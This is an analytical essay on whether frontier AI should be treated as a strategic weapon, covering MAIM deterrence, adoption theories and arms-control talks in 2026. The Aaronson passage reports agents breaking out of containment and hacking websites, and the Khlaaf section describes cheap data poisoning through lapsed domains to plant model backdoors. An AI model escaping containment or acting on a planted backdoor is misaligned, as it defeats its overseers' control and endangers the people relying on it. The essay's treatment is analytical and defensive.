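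### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than submit to it. They want to turn that expectation into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds, so the closer parallel is a strike on a country's nuclear programme before it has a bomb.

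Each side must be able to see when the other is doing something dangerous. The activity Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. Each side must also have a threat it can carry out. The threats they describe escalate from spying to covert interference with training runs, then open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally physical attacks on data centres, which they suggest building far from cities. Each side must also believe that the other would carry out its threat, but would hold off if the dangerous project stopped.

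They think saboteurs currently have the advantage. Large data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects too well, since a project that nobody could sabotage would frighten other states.

Critics replied quickly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances gradually, so it is unclear at which step towards American superintelligence China should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough red line, and that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could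 bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by bringing down the US power grid.

A vague threat can still work, but recent evidence makes fully autonomous AI research a worse red line than it looked in 2025. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that share keeps climbing, there may be no particular day when research becomes "fully autonomous". China would have to decide whether 60% or 90% was too much, using a figure that Anthropic calculates partly from Claude's own ratings.

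It would also have to find out the number. Wildeford and Delaney worry that states could hide their projects in concealed or scattered data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it, and that inspections and chips that report their location could help. These tools are good at finding computers, but a software-only singularity happens on computers the company already has, so a satellite would detect the same building giving off the same heat. METR was invited in, spent 11 weeks there, and still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence service would have to reach a clearer conclusion from outside, and then risk acting on it.

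The risk of escalation can be put more exactly. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's project will lead to domination, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *e* the chance that sabotage starts a major war. If domination and war would be equally bad, sabotage makes sense only when

*p* × *s* > *e*

A government that is 30% sure about the project and has a 50% chance of stopping it should therefore attack only if it puts the risk of war below 15%. The target can discourage an attack through secrecy, which lowers *p*, stronger defences, which lower *s*, and a promise to retaliate, which raises *e*. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks that Hendrycks and Khoja use as an example of successful ambiguity. If the threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja think, it should also deter China from attacking an American data centre,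 which is the attack MAIM relies on.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and an agreed escalation ladder would at least slow things down. This response is fair, but it supports MAIM only as a way to manage a crisis rather than prevent one.

I find the objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND the most damaging. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still push a determined rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. That would be useful, but it falls far short of the mutual restraint that the comparison with MAD suggests.

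*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks for changes that would make the deterrent work. MIRI is known for wanting to halt frontier development. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to a moratorium and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. That plan assumes outsiders can detect and stop progress at some point before it leads to smarter-than-human systems. MAIM depends on the same assumption, and the earlier that point is set, the more ordinary commercial work it forbids.

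Hendrycks himself has moved in this direction, calling in November 2026 for a pause on frontier training, according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, another panellist, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks and Khoja had described deterrence as a route to verified agreements, so Hendrycks's call for a pause doesn't contradict his earlier position, but it suggests he is less confident that threats alone will be enough.

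### Models and nuclear weapons, property by property

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Very large numbers of advanced chips, from a few suppliers | Largely, for training |
| Visibility | Tests shake the ground; inspectors can measure fissile material | Data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not | Partly |
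| Copying | Every warhead needs its own fissile core | Anyone with the weights can copy them for almost nothing | No |
| Destructive effect | Direct, immediate and well understood | Indirect, through people, software or other weapons | Not on present evidence |
| Defence | No reliable defence against a large attack | Defenders can use the same models, for example to fix software flaws | No |
| Civilian use | None for a warhead, much for reactors | Most use is civilian | Only with nuclear technology as a whole |

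The comparison is strongest for the inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like fissile material, tracking each one's location and stopping smugglers. This is at least possible because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

The number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI falls much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium and a modern weapon can work with about four, so the amount inspectors need to look for has barely changed in eighty years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Chip controls can therefore delay others in reaching a particular level, but to stop them permanently, the authorities would have to watch smaller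 and smaller buyers.

The ease of copying models weakens the comparison with strategic weapons, a problem its proponents sometimes overlook. They reasonably warn that China might steal the weights of an American model. Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. But if theft is that easy, the leader's advantage won't last, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. One can't be equally confident that a lead will be decisive and that a rival can copy the model, because a decisive lead depends on good security.

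The comparison is least established for destructive effect. A warhead destroys a city directly, however well or badly its use is planned, while a model has to act through something else, such as a computer network, a laboratory or an army, and each of these can fail or meet resistance. Testing is needed to determine how much today's models help attackers, and the answer differs between cyberattacks, pathogens and warheads.

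### What would count against the position

The argument is mostly about future systems, so its supporters can always answer a disappointing result by saying that superintelligence hasn't arrived yet, though some findings would be harder to dismiss this way.

Agents might come to do 80% or 90% of the work at AI companies while the models still improve at only about twice the old rate. That would suggest that experiments, chips or good ideas were limiting progress, and that a lead would not grow as the argument requires. METR could test this by repeating its assessment every year, provided that companies let it publish more of the evidence.

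Acceleration that stayed within programming and mathematics would also count against the position. Weapons depend on materials, manufacturing and testing, so a country could be far ahead in software and still take ten years to build a new submarine. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories could check this by recording how long comparable projects take, from first design to working equipment, with and without the newest models. Military exercises could test this more directly. If a force with this year's best model does no better than one with last year's, a lead of a few months has little military value.

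Another test is whether followers keep up as progress gets faster. If AI did more and more of the research and Chinese models still stayed as close to American ones in ability, not just in months, then whatever was speeding up the leader would be spreading too quickly to give it a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027, and Kokotajlo expects fully automated AI research that year, or perhaps in 2028 or 2029. If people are still choosing most of the experiments at the end of 2029, governments should put much less weight on the possibility of a sudden, decisive lead, although Erdil's forecast date of 2040 would still be eleven years away.

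## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon

Some political scientists and computer scientists expect AI to change war as much as electricity did, but slowly, through thousands of separate uses, and mostly to the advantage of countries that are good at using it. They doubt that most of the military benefit will go to whoever has the best model first, as the argument for a decisive lead assumes.

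Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made an early version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which described AI as "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon". A missile has one use, whereas the same image-recognition method can tag holiday photos or sort through drone footage, the original purpose of the Pentagon's Maven project. Asking whether AI is a strategic weapon is therefore a bit like asking whether the diesel engine is one, since the engine transformed war by powering tanks, lorries and submarines but is not itself a weapon.

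Horowitz argues that the effect of a military innovation depends on what it costs and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best battleship navy, so it used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less at stake in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. In the mid-19th century, all the European powers had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them.

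The article covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, and cited a survey in which just half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. That part is now dated, but the argument about organisations holds up better, because a model that can write, program and analyse images is more obviously general-purpose than anything Horowitz described.

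### How a technology spreads

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, has worked out the fullest theory of why wide use matters more than invention. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding thinks a country rises by getting a general-purpose technology into use across its whole economy, while his opponents hold that it rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else.

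One of the book's cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century, with the help of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. The process went roughly like this:

1. Inventors produce something with many possible uses. British engineers such as Henry Maudslay built many of the best early machine tools.
2. Other industries adapt it. American gunmakers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and makers of sewing machines and bicycles later copied the method.
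3. Schools train large numbers of ordinary engineers who can carry the technique from one industry to the next. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering.
4. Standards let firms build on each other's work. In 1864 William Sellers proposed a standard American screw thread, so that one factory's bolts would fit another's nuts.
5. The gains build up over decades, until the whole economy is more productive.

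By the 1850s the British government was buying American machines for its own rifle factory. Germany led the world in chemistry, the glamorous science of the period, but the United States became the largest industrial economy. However, Britain had a standard screw thread more than twenty years before William Sellers proposed an American one. The United States also had a bigger home market and plentiful cheap land and raw materials, so the adoption of new technology was probably one of several causes of its growth.

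*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains why general-purpose technologies take so long to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained very little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Productivity surged in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamos.

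### Russia's radios

Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the theory to armies by comparing how Britain and Russia adopted electricity. Russian electric mines were so good that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877. In 1904 Russian forces became the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, against Japanese warships. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than any other buyer in Russia.

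But Russia had few electricians and no leading electrical companies, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off imports, Russian industry couldn't make the missing parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. Its signallers lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so German commanders could read Russian marching orders, and their forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

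Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia struggled with electricity simply because it was poor and badly run. Submarines appeared in the same period but had few other uses. Russia did much better with them, with 18 before the war and its best classes matching foreign ones. A navy could build a good submarine with a small group of specialists, whereas electricity needed competent people nearly everywhere. The comparison helps, but it covers only one pair of countries, and Russian submarines relied on German engines.

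Electricity also strengthened countries in a way that had little to do with any weapon. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap electric power and mass production made much of that increase possible. If AI has a similar effect on manufacturing, its largest military effect may come from companies with no defence contracts.

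Based on this theory, Ding and Dafoe think armed forces need links to a wide base of competent AI engineers more than they need star researchers or the most advanced models.

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about which countries will gain from AI. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the advantage of moving first to be limited because AI is a general-purpose technology with commercial uses, and such technology spreads quickly and lets weaker countries catch up. Ding and Dafoe reply that armies are slow to adopt a general-purpose technology such as electricity even when they can buy the equipment, and that slow adoption favours countries with a strong civilian industry. Horowitz seems right that access to models will spread, and Ding seems right that countries will differ in their ability to use them. On either account, hiding the best model would do little to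 preserve a lead.

### Judging an AI office by adoption

A force with a worse model can benefit much more from AI if its staff use it for more of their work. In a hypothetical example, one force has this year's best model, which saves 40% of the time on any task where staff use it, but they use it for only 10% of their work. A rival has an older model that saves 25%, and uses it for 60% of its work. The first force saves 4% of its total working time, and the rival saves 15%.

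To raise the share of work that a model can help with, an office has to put its records into a form that software can read, get models approved for secret networks, teach staff when to distrust an answer, and drop procedures that no longer make sense. Giving every officer a licence achieves little if the maintenance records are still on paper. The Pentagon merged its AI and data teams in 2022 for much this reason, and the first pillar of NSPM-11 is adoption.

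A good measure of success is therefore how long a particular job takes, such as planning a convoy or finding a spare part, before and after the model is introduced, and how many errors get through. Counting users or announcing a contract with a famous company is a poor measure. By the better standard, it matters a great deal that Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't say in November 2026 who was running Maven, because that person has to persuade commanders to change how they work, which is harder than choosing a model.

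### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI across the whole economy. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its near future and to recommend how people should treat it. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

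In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, adoption by the first users, and later adaptation by organisations. A better model directly speeds up only the beginning of this process. He adds that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concedes that "AI as Technology" might have been a more accurate title for the original essay, since readers took "normal" to mean predictable. The essay had recommended resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, mainly as a defence against catastrophes. The guide says the essay should have been clearer that resilience also applies to more diffuse risks.

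In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy but not to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Slow adoption therefore doesn't justify dismissing the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

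### Buying, sharing and regulating

If use matters more than ownership, a government has little reason to build or own a frontier model. It should buy from several companies, so that it can switch when a better model appears and no single supplier can dictate terms. But each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so staff who have learned to catch one model's errors have to start again with the next.

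The case for sharing models with allies is also strong. Horowitz noted in 2018 that rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, have trouble recruiting soldiers and so would benefit greatly from machines that replace labour. Allies that use similar tools can also exchange data and plans more easily. But Russia's experience should worry them, because a country that imports all its models depends on foreign suppliers, as Russia did for electrical transformers. Such a country would want either a copy it can run itself or a domestic industry good enough to replace the imports.

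Horowitz expected technology with only military uses to spread slowly and to benefit whoever developed it first. That is a good reason for Los Alamos to keep a model trained on weapons test data secret, but a much weaker reason for secrecy about the general-purpose model it was built on.

On regulation, Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare a ban on releasing capable models with the US government's 1990s attempt to control encryption software. Officials restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

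They would rather the government pay for defences: helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software, rewarding researchers who report such flaws, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and that defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. They don't object to all controls; they call export limits on chips a modest measure and think testing a model before release can give defenders useful time. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, adds that the argument is compatible with laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

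The weak point is that resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among several agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at this, and suspect that officials like emergency powers partly because they are easier to use. They reply that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions alone gain very little time. That is a good reason to start on the defences immediately, but not to give up those months, which a hospital with unpatched computers may badly need.

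### Does AI spread like electricity?

The most obvious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity needed power stations and cables, while a company can release a new model to millions of people in an afternoon. Horowitz accepted part of this in 2018, since training a model takes expensive hardware but the finished product is software that needs far less computing to run. Los Alamos also offers some support for the objection, as Gary Grider was surprised by how quickly staff came to depend on the model on Venado.

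However, those staff were scientists who already worked at computers, and the model didn't threaten their standing. Armed forces find it much harder to adopt technology that threatens people's standing. Horowitz contrasts Maven, which sped up a tedious job for analysts, with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The Pentagon didn't fund the drone's production, which Horowitz attributes partly to bureaucratic resistance. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because captains didn't want to take orders from shore.

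AI agents are harder to reconcile with the theory that general-purpose technologies spread slowly because organisations must change to use them. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an agent can read the manuals, write code to connect two old databases and fill in the forms a clerk used to. If agents can adapt to an organisation as it is, much of the delay could disappear.

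The best reply so far is that agents are not yet reliable enough. In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, announced a paper that measures the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. If an agent completes a supply plan correctly 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but its chance of getting all ten right is only about 11%. A quartermaster needs the plan to be right every day, so somebody has to check it, and deciding who checks what still takes reorganising. This reply will get weaker as agents improve, since at 99% the chance of ten correct plans in a row is about 90%.

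AI advanced faster in mathematics partly because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail. Few military tasks are like that, though finding a way into a computer network is.

Still, the pace of AI progress in 2026 should trouble anyone who holds this view. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed on the signs that it was time to panic: agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Both have now happened. Aaronson has no patience with people who respond to each advance by naming another that would change their minds. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a researcher at METR, reports that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 of AI's software engineering ability looked much too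 cautious a month later.

Ding and Dafoe anticipated this objection and said it confuses rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armed forces. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists an essay arguing that no threshold of ability will produce sudden effects. The economic evidence mostly supported their view in May 2026. That month, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5% and employment was rising among radiologists, who had once seemed likely to lose their jobs to AI.

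The distinction between progress and adoption is sound, but the dates are less certain. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, some forty years after the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledged evidence that newer technologies produce their benefits faster. If AI took half as long as electricity, those effects would arrive in the early 2030s, well within the service life of ships the Pentagon is ordering now, so a planner who accepts the whole theory can still have reason to hurry.

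Thompson admires the "normal technology" essay and accepts much of it, but worries that if AI learns to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a durable advantage. No earlier general-purpose technology could improve itself, so the history of electricity can't settle the question. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related and logically sound point that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. But it doesn't follow that the government should own the models, since even a self-improving model would need factories, trained crews and commanders willing to use it before it changed a battle. This argument about adoption is most convincing if leads in AI stay modest, and much less convincing if a self-improving model could also run the factories.

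### Tests of the adoption argument

Both camps think frontier models matter to armed forces. Horowitz warned that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's experience with aircraft carriers, and Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform war as deeply as electricity did. All three disagree with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks about whether a government should worry more about a rival's best model or about how well that rival uses ordinary ones.

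An exercise could test this fairly directly. Some headquarters staffs would get the newest model and others one from a year earlier, and half of each group would also get six months' training and properly organised data. If untrained staffs with the newest model regularly beat trained staffs with the older one, owning the best model matters more than this view implies. The Pentagon would have to repeat the exercise every year or so, because the result might change with the next model.

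Ding's theory depends on a delay between a model's release and its routine use. If armed forces cut that delay from years to weeks without retraining people or changing who approves what, agents would have removed it. It would also count against the theory if a country with few engineers and poor data bought or stole a leading model and quickly caught up with forces that had spent a decade preparing.

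Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience over restriction would be harder to defend if hospitals and power companies suffered steadily worse attacks despite having the same models as their attackers and the money and time to use them. AI could still be a general-purpose technology like electricity, but governments would have a much better reason to control who gets the most capable models.

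## The case that treating models as weapons adds to the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jeffrey Ding disagree about what countries should compete for, but both expect them to compete. Other critics, including arms control specialists, civil liberties campaigners and safety engineers, think treating AI as a weapons contest creates much of the danger. In their view, a government that sees a frontier model as a weapon will hurry to use it, hide it from people who might find its faults, and trust it with work it isn't fit for.

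Critics of treating models as weapons make three arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the others. The first is that rivals who believe they are in a race will cut safety work. The second is that secrecy prevents independent scrutiny of models. The third is that using commercial models in military systems introduces the models' faults and personal data from their training.

### Race pressure and human control

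In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that the major powers are developing AI weapons faster than researchers are learning to make them safe. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab, but write in a personal capacity.

Fujimoto and Benz expect competition to gradually reduce human control. A commander who compares a human operator with a faster, cheaper system will usually pick the system, and refusing may look irresponsible. Each replacement makes operations harder to follow, until nobody can supervise them properly, even though no one decided to give up control. They conclude that each country may be safer if it insists that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons.

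Critics of treating models as weapons cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged this to be a false alarm; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. One case can't prove that people judge better than machines, but an officer expected to keep pace with an automated enemy would have had less time to doubt the warning.

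Fujimoto and Benz rely on the comparison with nuclear weapons throughout, and even count Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a kind of arms control. They want governments to copy the treaties and inspections of the nuclear age, while Aschenbrenner wants them to copy the crash programme. Jason Pruet's unease with the arms-race frame shows that the worry also exists inside the weapons laboratories.

### How two careful countries can end up racing

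A race can start even if neither side wants one. Suppose countries A and B each have a new military model, and each must choose whether to finish the safety tests (be careful) or skip them (rush). The invented payoffs below show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer the outcome in which both are careful. If A is sure that B will be careful, A should be careful too, because its payoff is then 4 rather than the 3 it would get by rushing. If A thinks B will rush with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and rushing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so being careful is better only if *p* is below one-third.

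A can't see B's real preferences. Suppose it believes there is a 25% chance that B is a committed racer who will rush whatever A does. That alone is not enough to make A rush, but a B that would rather be careful might also rush out of fear of A. If A thinks the chance that a careful B would do this is more than one in nine, its estimate of *p* passes one-third (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/9 = 1/3), and A rushes. B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and each has seen the other rush, which seems to confirm its suspicion.

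Talk of decisive weapons makes this outcome more likely because it makes being careful alone seem worse. If falling behind means losing a war, A might score being careful alone at −4 instead of 0. The threshold then drops from one-third to one-seventh, and the original 25% suspicion is enough to start the race.

Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

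Reassurance would fail in this example if B scored 5 for rushing alone, because B would then prefer winning to mutual care and there would be no misunderstanding to clear up. Only inspection or enforcement would help. The evidence on whether this describes the United States and China is ambiguous. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation, but also Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Such language could come from a country that wants to dominate or from one that fears being dominated.

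### What secrecy removes

When a company sells a model to the public, outside researchers can test it and publish what they find. They can't do that on a classified network, and staff who discover a fault there may not be free to describe it. Published rules matter more for classified work because they give Congress and inspectors a standard to apply to what the public never sees.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group, thinks NSPM-11 discarded those rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes how the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum steps for managing risk. NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without a new framework. EPIC also objects that Trump's text refers to the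 privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but a requirement to obey the law doesn't specify what an analyst should check before trusting a model. The old framework banned removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal 2025, so that safeguard at least partly survives.

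EPIC's criticism, published four days after the memorandum, objects to the loss of safeguards, not to secrecy itself. Secrecy makes the loss more serious, because an agency could stop checking for a particular harm without anyone outside finding out. The governance policy due that September may have restored some of those safeguards, but there is no confirmed public version.

### Faults and personal data in commercial models

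*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that governments worry so much about AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that they neglect how armed forces already use it to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. The paper is about foundation models, which include language models and general-purpose image models.

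Developers train these models partly on personal information that they scrape from websites or buy from data brokers. An attacker who asks the right questions can sometimes recover pieces of the training data, or work out whether a particular record was in it. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that adversaries will use commercial models to identify and track people, and that armies will turn the same data into target lists. They cite as a warning Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, though they acknowledge that it isn't a foundation model.

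The leak probably matters less than they suggest. An intelligence service can get someone's address more reliably by buying it from a broker than by prompting a model. The greater danger is that a model can search and combine millions of records very quickly, and it could do that even if its developers had removed every name from the training text.

Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger argument about sabotage. Developers train commercial models on billions of web pages and on ratings from contract workers, any of whom could give deliberately bad feedback, so nobody can trace a model's origins as weapons engineers trace the parts of a warhead. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini that shows how cheap tampering can be. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, so when a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the name and put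 different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a collection of 400 million.

An attacker could use such tampering to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. An isolated network like the one at Los Alamos keeps outsiders from querying the model, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the weights when the model is installed.

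Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments may need to separate military AI from commercial models, and should study whether they can build military-only models from scratch. They concede that these models would still make mistakes. Building them would also be enormously expensive. The proposal conflicts with the complaint about secrecy, because almost nobody outside government could try a military-only model. It would lack the millions of people who use a popular commercial model every day and come across its faults.

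The paper's claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is hard to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The paper also claims that attacks through a model's answers make debates about releasing weights futile. That was too strong even in 2024, because only someone with the weights gets the model's full ability.

### Arms control proposals in late 2026

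The most widely accepted proposal is to keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control that decision. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

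Requiring humans to be "involved" in decisions to use weapons is a weak safeguard, since an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets an hour is involved in all of them. Even if humans kept firm control over nuclear launches, machines would still produce the warnings, and the false alarm in 1983 came from the Soviet warning system. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI sorting the incoming information. The plan they describe also includes nuclear command and communications. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover early warning, perhaps by requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor that doesn't use the same software.

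Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments might find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other questions about either technology. Agreement on nuclear weapons alone has become harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

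Work on hotlines for AI incidents has moved faster. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After that month's summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and hold another AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models too. There is no confirmed public account of the November session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

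Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other) rather than arms control, because neither includes a way to verify or enforce compliance. In the two-country example, such measures would work by lowering *p*. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, sums up the problem. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, including whether a company's failure counts as well as an army's.

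Verification of large computing sites is still a research proposal. Fujimoto and Benz want participating countries to monitor the computing used for military AI with tamper-evident equipment. They limit the idea to military systems to avoid burdening civilian research. They also suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this yet. But the limit creates a loophole, because an army could train its model in a commercial data centre.

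International declarations on military AI are voluntary and losing support. More than 50 countries have endorsed a declaration the United States launched in 2023, but China has not. About 60 countries backed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in 2024, again without China. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, and the United States and China did not. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

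### Three replies

Bessent replies that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping development on its own. It is a much weaker objection to a hotline or a ban on automated nuclear launch, which would leave both countries free to build better models. Its strength against limits on computing is somewhere in between, since a country that obeyed them while its rival cheated could lose a lot.

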